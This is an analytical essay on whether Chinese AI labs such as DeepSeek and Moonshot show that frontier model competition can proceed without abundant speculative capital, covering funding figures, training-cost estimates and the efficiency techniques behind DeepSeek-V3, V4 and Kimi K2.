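# Chinese AI labs under capital and compute scarcity: a test of whether frontier competition needs abundant speculative money

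## The claim that frontier AI competition needs abundant speculative capital

Several Chinese companies make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that come within months of the best American ones. The best known are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; the start-ups Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax; and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company whose models are called Qwen. They have had much less money than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and US export controls have restricted their access to advanced AI chips. People cite their record when they argue about whether competition at the frontier would slow down if investors stopped paying for it. The frontier here means the capability of the best publicly available models at a given date.

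Much of the money behind OpenAI and Anthropic is speculative capital, which people invest mainly because they hope the company will be worth far more later. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September at $183 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A lab can also fund itself from trading profits, a parent company's earnings, or state and strategic funds, and Chinese labs have relied much more on these sources.

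### From investors' money to better models

The argument that frontier AI competition needs abundant speculative capital starts from the cost of compute, the chips and chip time used to develop, train and serve a model. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute, and they have to pay for it before they know what a model will earn. Investors cover the gap between spending and revenue while they expect large future profits. If investors stop expecting those profits, developers buy less compute and the models improve more slowly.

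*International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, makes roughly this argument. The experts put the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million, and of a next-generation run at $1 billion to $10 billion. They warn that companies may cut such investments sharply if they fail to bring in revenue. Training compute, which has been growing about fivefold a year, would then grow substantially more slowly, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a milder version, in which investors facing uncertain returns pay for one step and see what the product earns before deciding about the next.

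The damage from a crash would depend on who is paying for AI development. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* contrasts the big technology companies, several of which had long-unspent cash, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which need lenders and investors to stay confident. Companies with large reserves could even gain from a crash by buying compute cheaply. The article still concludes that a crash which scared off the wider pool of investors would probably delay human-level AI. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a bust would squeeze American firms, while China's mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital would partly shield its own. Its premise that language models were reaching a plateau has turned out to be wrong, but its point about funding does not depend on that premise.

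Anthropic still had most of its investors' money when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, so customers were by then paying for a large part of its computing. But Anthropic had also committed to roughly $800 billion of future compute, several times what it had in the bank. Investors' money may matter more as backing for such commitments than as cash already spent, in which case a bust would hit the next models harder than the present ones.

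### Parameters, tokens and training runs

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, called parameters. It takes in and produces text in pieces called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts each next token in a long stretch of text, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions.

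Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and they have a standard estimate for it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The word "active" matters because many recent models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters on any one token. Such a model can store a great deal while needing little computation per token.

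For example, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which made the company famous in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and the research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with 4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's o1, the model R1 was a response to, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the o1 figure is a speculative guess. The formula covers only the main stage of training, in which the model learns from existing text. Later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its own successes, must be counted separately.

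The formula gives the size of one run. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a lab runs experiments. It trains small trial models and tests whether new methods still work at larger scale, and some of its runs fail. Most of the compute that AI companies buy for research goes into these experiments, and Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on them than on final runs. The price of the final run alone, such as the widely quoted $5.6 million for a DeepSeek model, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a lab that can carry it out.

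Most of the Chinese models in question are open-weight, which means the developer releases the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights closed and sell access to their models. Open weights usually come without the training data, so a downloader doesn't get everything needed to reproduce the model. But outsiders can still test a lab's claims about its model, and rivals, including American ones, can study what the lab did.

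### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue about the Chinese labs often treat three claims as one. The entry claim is that a lab needs abundant speculative capital to get near the frontier. The leadership claim is that a lab needs it to set the frontier. The speed claim is that such capital speeds up the whole race, whether or not any lab needs it.

The entry claim is a claim of necessity, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The lab must have been near the frontier on more than a few tests that its engineers had prepared the model for. It must also have lacked money, and a lab with no outside investors may still have a rich parent company. The example is harder to interpret if the lab reused methods that richer rivals had paid to discover, or relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In that case the lab did not need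 speculative capital, but its rivals may have needed it to produce what the lab reused. The example would then refute the claim for individual labs but leave open whether the field would have got as far if no lab had such capital.

A lab that stays a few months behind cannot refute the claim that leading the frontier requires abundant speculative capital, however little it spends. The absence of a Chinese leader does not confirm the claim either, because Chinese labs have been short of both chips and money, and it is hard to tell which shortage held them back. Google is arguably a better counterexample. It developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, while funding itself from its own earnings. If a company can set the frontier using its profits, leadership may require a great deal of capital, but not speculative capital.

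No counterexample can refute the claim that speculative capital speeds up AI progress, because labs that manage without it might still go faster with it. Testing the claim requires comparing how fast capability grows with the money to how fast it would grow without it.

The most explicit attempt at part of this comparison comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

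Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, so the growth of A depends on experimental compute E, with an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio can hold steady only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Both routes to a longer time horizon thus lead back to compute. If training and experimental compute grow together at a rate g, the time horizon grows at

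ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from one per cent more training compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over those years, which implies that ε is constant, and so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single slope fitted the relation between compute and time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute), with some flattening at the top. They then projected progress using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven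 years.

The forecast assumes a slowdown far gentler than a crash, so if the model is right, a real bust would slow progress more. However, the model makes the strong assumption that compute is the only thing limiting research on algorithms. This rules out AI systems doing enough of the research to speed it up on their own, and two model families provide only a weak test. The model also covers only how compute affects progress, not whether a bust would reduce compute. Share prices can fall a long way while companies with steady revenue from other businesses keep building data centres.

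The speed of Chinese labs' progress is hard to use as evidence for or against the claim. A lab that stays a constant distance behind the leader improves as fast as the leader does, but if some of its progress comes from learning from the leader, its pace doesn't show how fast it could improve alone. A change in pace at a lab whose funding changed would be better evidence, and several Chinese labs did receive large sums in 2026. Interpreting such a change would still require checking whether the frontier sped up over the same months and whether the lab could buy chips with the money.

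### How large the gap in money is

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI funding usually look at private investment, meaning venture capital and similar deals. By Stanford HAI's count, American AI companies received 23 times as much in 2025 as Chinese ones. The ratio is smaller for spending on data centres and other fixed assets. The capital-spending rows below are estimates by the investment firm Capital Group, reported by Lee in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The ratios for generative AI and for 2013–2025 are calculated from the dollar figures.

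| Measure (US$ billion) | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| Of this, generative AI | 163.6 | 1.5 | about 110 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | about 6 to 1 |
| Capital spending of large technology companies, 2025 | 425 | 57 | 7.5 to 1 |
| The same, 2026 estimate | 791 | 118 | 6.7 to 1 |

Other estimates of capital spending cover different companies but give similar figures. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, puts China's AI buildout at 15% to 20% of the American level and forecasts capital spending of $139 billion in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

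These are national totals, and most of the spending covers services to customers as well as new models. Comparing individual labs tests the three claims more directly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI data reprinted by Stanford HAI put that year's compute spending at about $6.8 billion for Anthropic and $16.3 billion for OpenAI, which would mean the two Chinese start-ups spent less than $700 million combined.

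The 23 to 1 figure, however, makes Chinese labs look poorer than they are. It counts only financing deals, so it omits what a parent company spends from its own funds. DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, could build a leading lab without adding to the Chinese total. Alibaba's capital expenditure from April to June 2026 was 67.7 billion yuan, about $10 billion, which is not far short of all the private investment that Chinese AI companies received in 2025. Not all of Alibaba's spending went into AI, however, and the American total omits the same kind of spending by Google and Microsoft.

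State money is missing too. Stanford HAI notes that Chinese government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and serve its industrial priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025, although it covers a longer period and AI firms of every kind. It is unclear how much reached language model developers. In 2025 the government added a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, and according to Lee it has since considered spending about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of data centres.

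Wages are also lower in China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one even after adjusting for the cost of living. *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) gives an average of about $57,000 for Chinese AI engineers in general, and reports that data centres get cheap electricity, discounted land and local subsidies. A dollar therefore buys more research in China, but not obviously more computing, because lower wages don't make advanced chips cheaper or less scarce, and the gap in compute between the labs is about ten to one or worse.

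### How people read the Chinese record

Ngai and Leung write that DeepSeek upset the industry's belief that nobody could challenge American models backed by so much compute, talent and capital. Lee concludes that lower private investment has not kept China from rapidly closing the gap, but he doubts that efficiency can offset the shortage of capital indefinitely. The Brookings commentary describes the Chinese labs as making a different bet, on efficiency and adoption, and asks whether the United States is running the right race. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also credits efficiency but notes that US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points to the number of labs in China, which has dozens, each in his view strong enough to change the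 economics of AI.

Epoch AI argues that efficiency cannot replace money. A lab with little compute can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or distil their models, but each of these closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab much more than the richer one. Epoch AI thinks only distillation clearly does. Its guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

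Some of the strongest doubts come from the Chinese labs themselves. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *China's AI financing gap*. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects finance to be a more decisive constraint than chips in the long run. Revenue figures give his view some support. Stan reports that China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, supports both sides of the dispute, reporting that the Chinese start-ups are only months behind on a tenth of the funds but need new funding.

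These people disagree less than they seem to, because "months behind" and "a tenth of the compute" can describe the same position. Suppose that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the figure in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute 3.5 times as useful every year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. A frontier lab's effective compute then grows about 17-fold a year, and a rival with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute is where the frontier lab was about ten months earlier. This rough calculation uses growth rates from 2025 and generously assumes that the poorer lab gets every algorithm as soon as the richer one has it. But it means that a ten-month lag between the release of a frontier model and the release of a Chinese model of equal measured capability would need no special explanation. A lag of three or four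 months would need one, as would a lag that stayed short while the gap in compute grew.

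## DeepSeek: a hedge fund's lab and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek came within months of the frontier before it had any outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares using mathematical models. According to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025), Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, when the project was still a hobby. The first US export controls came a year later.

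### Paid for by trading profits

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large models, and Liang set up DeepSeek to build them. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from that May, he said the models needed a new company because they had no direct connection with finance. By then the fund had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants.

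In July 2024 Liang gave a second interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked about financing, he said he had no short-term plans to raise any. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and he blamed the bans on shipments of advanced chips instead. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. Most Chinese companies at the time were copying the design of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Liang thought that design was two generations behind, so he put his researchers to work on new ones.

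High-Flyer could afford this. It managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion), and its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026) ranks it second that year among the larger Chinese funds of its kind. FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025* (2026) roughly estimates that such returns could have produced over $700 million in fees. How much of this went to DeepSeek is not public. The income also depended partly on the stock market, because High-Flyer had moved towards strategies that buy shares but do not bet against them. A slump in Chinese shares could therefore have squeezed DeepSeek's budget, even though the lab had no outside investors.

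DeepSeek also had some revenue. It calculated in February 2025 that its R1 model could bring in $562,027 a day from developers, at a profit of 545% over costs, a figure that ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* repeats. That implies computing costs of about $87,000 a day. Liang stayed in control, and his total ownership rose to 84.3% in April 2026, according to the financial news site Caproasia. The first outside investors, including Tencent, arrived in the middle of that year (Fortune, 2026).

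### What the $5.6 million paid for

The $5.6 million figure that made DeepSeek famous is the cost of training V3, which it released in December 2024 and then used as the base for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this cost by multiplying the GPU-hours used in the final training run (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2. The chip was the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower connections to other chips.

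| Stage of training V3 | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on answers and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $5.6 million figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for the run. The main stage of training took less than two months.

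The chip-hours DeepSeek reported look plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or around a third of the H800's maximum of about 990 trillion at standard 16-bit precision. That fraction is ordinary for a well-run cluster. Anyone who downloads the model can check the parameter count, but not the token count.

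The dispute has mostly been about what the figure leaves out. DeepSeek's engineers state that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of an internal R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours in the last row of the table do not include the work of creating that model.

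R1's reinforcement learning added only about $294,000 in computing costs, according to a peer-reviewed account cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). With V3's final run, the total was less than $6 million for a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. Investors took the figure as news about how much computing AI would need, and chip companies' shares fell sharply.

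The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that all the servers behind DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. It believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had ordered many H20s, a weaker chip made for China. DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. The estimate is uncertain, and the often-quoted guess of 50,000 chips is not independent support because it comes from the same firm's chief analyst.

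If the fleet was close to that size, the final run was a small part of DeepSeek's computing. Twenty thousand chips running for a year supply 175 million GPU-hours, and V3's run took 1.6% of that. Counting the full $1.6 billion as V3's cost would also be misleading, because the servers last for years and were also used to train other models, answer users and trade shares. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run for someone who already knows exactly what to do. Developing the ability to do it would have cost a company at least hundreds of millions of dollars, if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right.

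### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that even the run's cost was unremarkable, in comments quoted by Data Center Dynamics. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and V3 came about a year after the American models it resembled. He also judged V3 worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute. Combining the two factors, he concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as they did.

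Amodei's numbers fit, at least for his own company. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, and he put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. The factor of two is the weak point, because V3 was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. If those tests are right, V3 cost about half what the trend predicts. Amodei also had an interest in the matter, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls.

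Taboga quotes estimates from Stanford's AI Index that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. At a fourfold fall per year, the cost of matching it should have dropped about elevenfold in that time, to $7 million. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 and cost a little less than that, so it was somewhat ahead of the trend. Llama was only five months older than V3 but cost 30 times as much. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek was about as efficient as the best American labs, or slightly better, and far more efficient than Meta.

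Even if DeepSeek only matched the trend, that would still matter for the entry claim. The trend describes the progress of the whole field, and a hedge fund's lab had kept up with it even though most of the field had far more money.

### How DeepSeek cut the cost of computing

The largest saving came from the mixture of experts. V3 has 61 layers, and in all but the first three DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert works on every token. For the others, a component called a router works as follows:

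1. It calculates a score for each of the 256 remaining experts, according to how well the expert suits the token.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. The model runs only those eight and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher scores.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, for each token. A conventional model of the same size, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need 18 times as much computing per token. That overstates the saving, because a smaller conventional model could be as good as V3. Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model, needs 11 times as much computing per token as V3, and DeepSeek's engineers rated V3 the stronger of the two.

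Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Because the experts sit on different chips, some chips are overloaded while others wait. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bonus that affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. After every training step, the system lowered the bonus by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by the same amount for underused ones. This evened out the load with much less damage to the model.

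#### Hiding the communication

Spreading experts over many chips adds communication time, because each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. The H800's slow connections increased that time. For V3, communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle for roughly half the time.

DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe to avoid this. It divides the training data into small batches and feeds them through the chips from both ends of the model. While the data for one batch is in transit, the chip computes on another. The engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle traffic, and they limited the router to experts on at most four machines per token. Almost all the communication then happened during computation. In the best case this nearly doubles training speed, before accounting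 for the 15% of each chip reserved for traffic.

Export controls had led Nvidia to slow the connections between the chips it sold in China. DeepSeek recovered most of the lost speed with software, but it had no similar way to make up for having too few chips.

#### Training with 8-bit numbers

Labs usually train with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed of a calculation and halves the memory it needs, but 8 bits can represent only 256 values. Before converting a set of numbers, the software has to scale them to fit the range those values cover. If one number is much larger than the rest, the scaling pushes the others towards zero and the model loses information.

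DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters, so that an extreme value reduces the precision of only its own group. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the results of 8-bit multiplications, which led to errors of nearly 2% in a test on random numbers. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to more precise hardware after every 128 additions. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the router and the attention mechanism, at higher precision.

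The engineers tested their 8-bit training method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The training error stayed within 0.25% of the error for 16-bit versions, a difference no larger than random variation between runs. They describe V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model.

#### Latent attention

When a language model writes, it uses a mechanism called attention to relate each new token to the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text each time, the chip stores two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for each earlier token in every layer. The model uses the keys to calculate how relevant each token is, and the values hold the information it takes from them. For long texts, this store fills the chip's memory and limits how many users the chip can serve.

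V3's attention has 128 parallel parts, called heads, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token and layer. With DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, the chip stores only a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, 57 times fewer. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, the stored data shrinks from about 510 gigabytes to 9, at two bytes per number, while an H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

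The reduction is smaller in a fairer comparison with the many models that already let groups of heads share keys and values. These models commonly use eight sets of keys and values, which requires 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. Latent attention reduces that by a factor of about 3.6.

Latent attention mainly reduces the cost of running a model, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices better than it explains the $5.6 million training run. DeepSeek introduced it in V2, in May 2024, and charged one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price. Liang insisted that the price left a small profit. The idea came from a young researcher, and a team then spent months getting it to work. DeepSeek excluded this kind of research from the $5.6 million it reported for V3.

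#### Cheaper reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning DeepSeek uses a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. To learn efficiently from the model's attempts at a problem, the software has to know whether an attempt was better than expected, since solving an easy problem teaches the model little. A common approach is to train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO has no such model. The main model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the software compares each answer with the group:

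advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model generates eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the correct answers in proportion. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. The method saves the memory and computing that the second model would need, but it requires many answers to each problem, which latent attention makes more efficient to generate.

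DeepSeek published all these methods, so richer labs can use them too. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that such methods can close the gap in compute.

### From V3.2 to V4

Latent attention reduces the data the chip stores for each earlier token, but the model still attends to all of those tokens whenever it generates a new one. The work of processing a text therefore grows with the square of its length. This became a serious problem once models began to reason at length and work through large collections of documents and code.

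DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in V3.2, a 2025 model the same size as V3. A small component called an indexer estimates how relevant each earlier token is, and the full attention mechanism then processes only the highest-scoring ones. The indexer still has to go through the whole text, but its calculations are much smaller than those of full attention.

V4, released as a preview in April 2026, takes this further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, most of the model's layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first compresses every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer picks the 1,024 most relevant entries. The second compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind therefore uses 1,024 of 250,000 entries, while the second uses about 7,800. Both also use the last 128 tokens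 uncompressed, so the model keeps the details of the most recent text.

With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro, the larger version, uses 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much storage for keys and values, although it has more active parameters. V4's storage is about 2% of what the common arrangement of eight shared sets of keys and values needs.

| | V3 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
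|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Main training, by the formula (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The smaller V4 Flash is perhaps the better evidence of improved efficiency. Its main training took about a quarter less compute than V3's. Before the later stages of training, it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests but did worse on some coding and mathematics tests.

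V4 Pro was harder to train than V3, whose engineers had reported no serious jumps in training error and no need to go back to an earlier state of the model. V4's error jumped repeatedly, and going back helped only until the next jump. The engineers traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They capped those values and, whenever the error jumped, had the router use slightly older parameters for a while. Using older parameters slows training by about 20% while it is active, and the engineers admit they don't fully understand why it works.

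DeepSeek also changed the later stages of training. It used GRPO to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. This is a form of distillation, but the teachers were DeepSeek's own models.

DeepSeek has disclosed less about V4's cost than about V3's. The V3 report begins with a cost table, but the V4 report has no chip count, GPU-hours or price in its introduction or its description of the training set-up. V4 Pro's main training required about three times as much computing as V3's, so at the same speed and rental price it would have cost roughly $16 million. The true figure could be quite different, because DeepSeek may have used different chips and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have grown a great deal since R1.

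The report doesn't settle which chips trained V4 either. DeepSeek tested its communication-hiding software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. The version of the software it released publicly is for Nvidia chips. The test shows that V4 can run on Huawei chips, but that is easier than training on them. In leaked minutes of an investor meeting, which ChinaTalk analysed in August 2026, Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips, which also suggests that DeepSeek had yet to do it. He mentioned an allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, but said DeepSeek needed them less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

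### How strong a test V4 is

V4, the last flagship model DeepSeek made without outside money, was close to the frontier by the company's own account. On reasoning tests, it did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's engineers concluded that they were three to six months behind the frontier. They also found V4 slightly worse than the leading closed models at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools.

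If that is even roughly right, the entry claim is false as a general rule. Liang was arguably speculating too, since he spent heavily on a lab with little revenue in the hope of building human-level AI, but he was spending profits that High-Flyer had already made. If valuations had fallen or other investors had lost faith in AI, nobody could have withdrawn that money. People who predict that a crash would end the race have that kind of withdrawal in mind.

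DeepSeek is much weaker evidence that a lab can get near the frontier cheaply. It had a rich owner and thousands of advanced chips acquired before the export controls. Few founders could copy this, which matters a good deal for how many labs would keep competing after a crash.

The lag that DeepSeek reports is also surprisingly short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, some 30 times the rough estimate for V4 Pro. If effective compute at the frontier grows 17-fold a year, a lab with the same algorithms and a thirtieth of the compute should be about 15 months behind. The reported lag may be shorter because V4's later training cost far more than the estimate allows for, which would narrow the gap in compute. DeepSeek may also have better methods than its rivals, or its tests may overstate how well its models perform. It may also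 have learned a lot from its rivals. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, and R1 followed within months. To the extent that such learning explains the short lag, DeepSeek benefited from the money OpenAI's investors provided, even though it needed no investors of its own.

Liang's view of money had changed by 2026. In an unconfirmed transcript of the investors' meeting, partly translated by the business newsletter The Low Down, he says that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality data as American labs, because experts have to write or label it by hand and they cost as much in China as in the United States. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing this work themselves. Later in the meeting he said instead that the real bottleneck was time and that the existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible. He was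 talking to potential investors, so neither statement deserves much weight alone. But Stan quotes him as saying that DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models, and he was now raising money, which he had had no plans to do two years earlier. High-Flyer's profits were enough to bring DeepSeek close to the frontier up to April 2026, but Liang evidently doubted that they would be enough for the next models.

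## Moonshot: from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 on rented chips

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, raised its money from venture investors and larger companies, including Alibaba, rather than from a hedge fund. It reportedly trained its largest model on rented chips. Because Moonshot relied on speculative capital, its success can't refute the entry claim as DeepSeek's V4 does. But it gives some idea of how much money counts as "abundant" and how far better methods can substitute for more chips.

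### K2 and the $4.6 million figure

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts the main stage of training at

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about a tenth less than for DeepSeek-V3. K2 also resembles V3 in other ways. It has the same number of layers, the same latent attention and a similar arrangement of experts, so Moonshot started from a design that DeepSeek had already paid to develop.

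In Moonshot's own tests, K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. Claude 4 Opus solved 72.5% and GPT-4.1 54.6%. Moonshot compared K2 only with models that answered without reasoning at length first, which made K2 look somewhat stronger by comparison.

K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length, followed in November 2025. Press reports said it had cost $4.6 million to train, and Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin replied that this was not an official figure. Renting chips for K2's main training would have cost about $4.8 million at V3's training speed and assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The reported figure is therefore believable as the cost of one training run but, as with V3, not as the cost of developing the model.

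Moonshot kept building on K2 for several months. For K2.5, released in January 2026, it trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which roughly doubled the computing used in the main stage of training. K2.6 came out in April.

### How Moonshot got more out of K2's training

#### A more efficient optimizer

The optimizer is the part of the training software that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The most common one, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Moonshot prefers Muon, which adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the change across different directions, so that a few dominant patterns don't take up most of the learning. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon produced a substantially better model than AdamW from the same compute and data.

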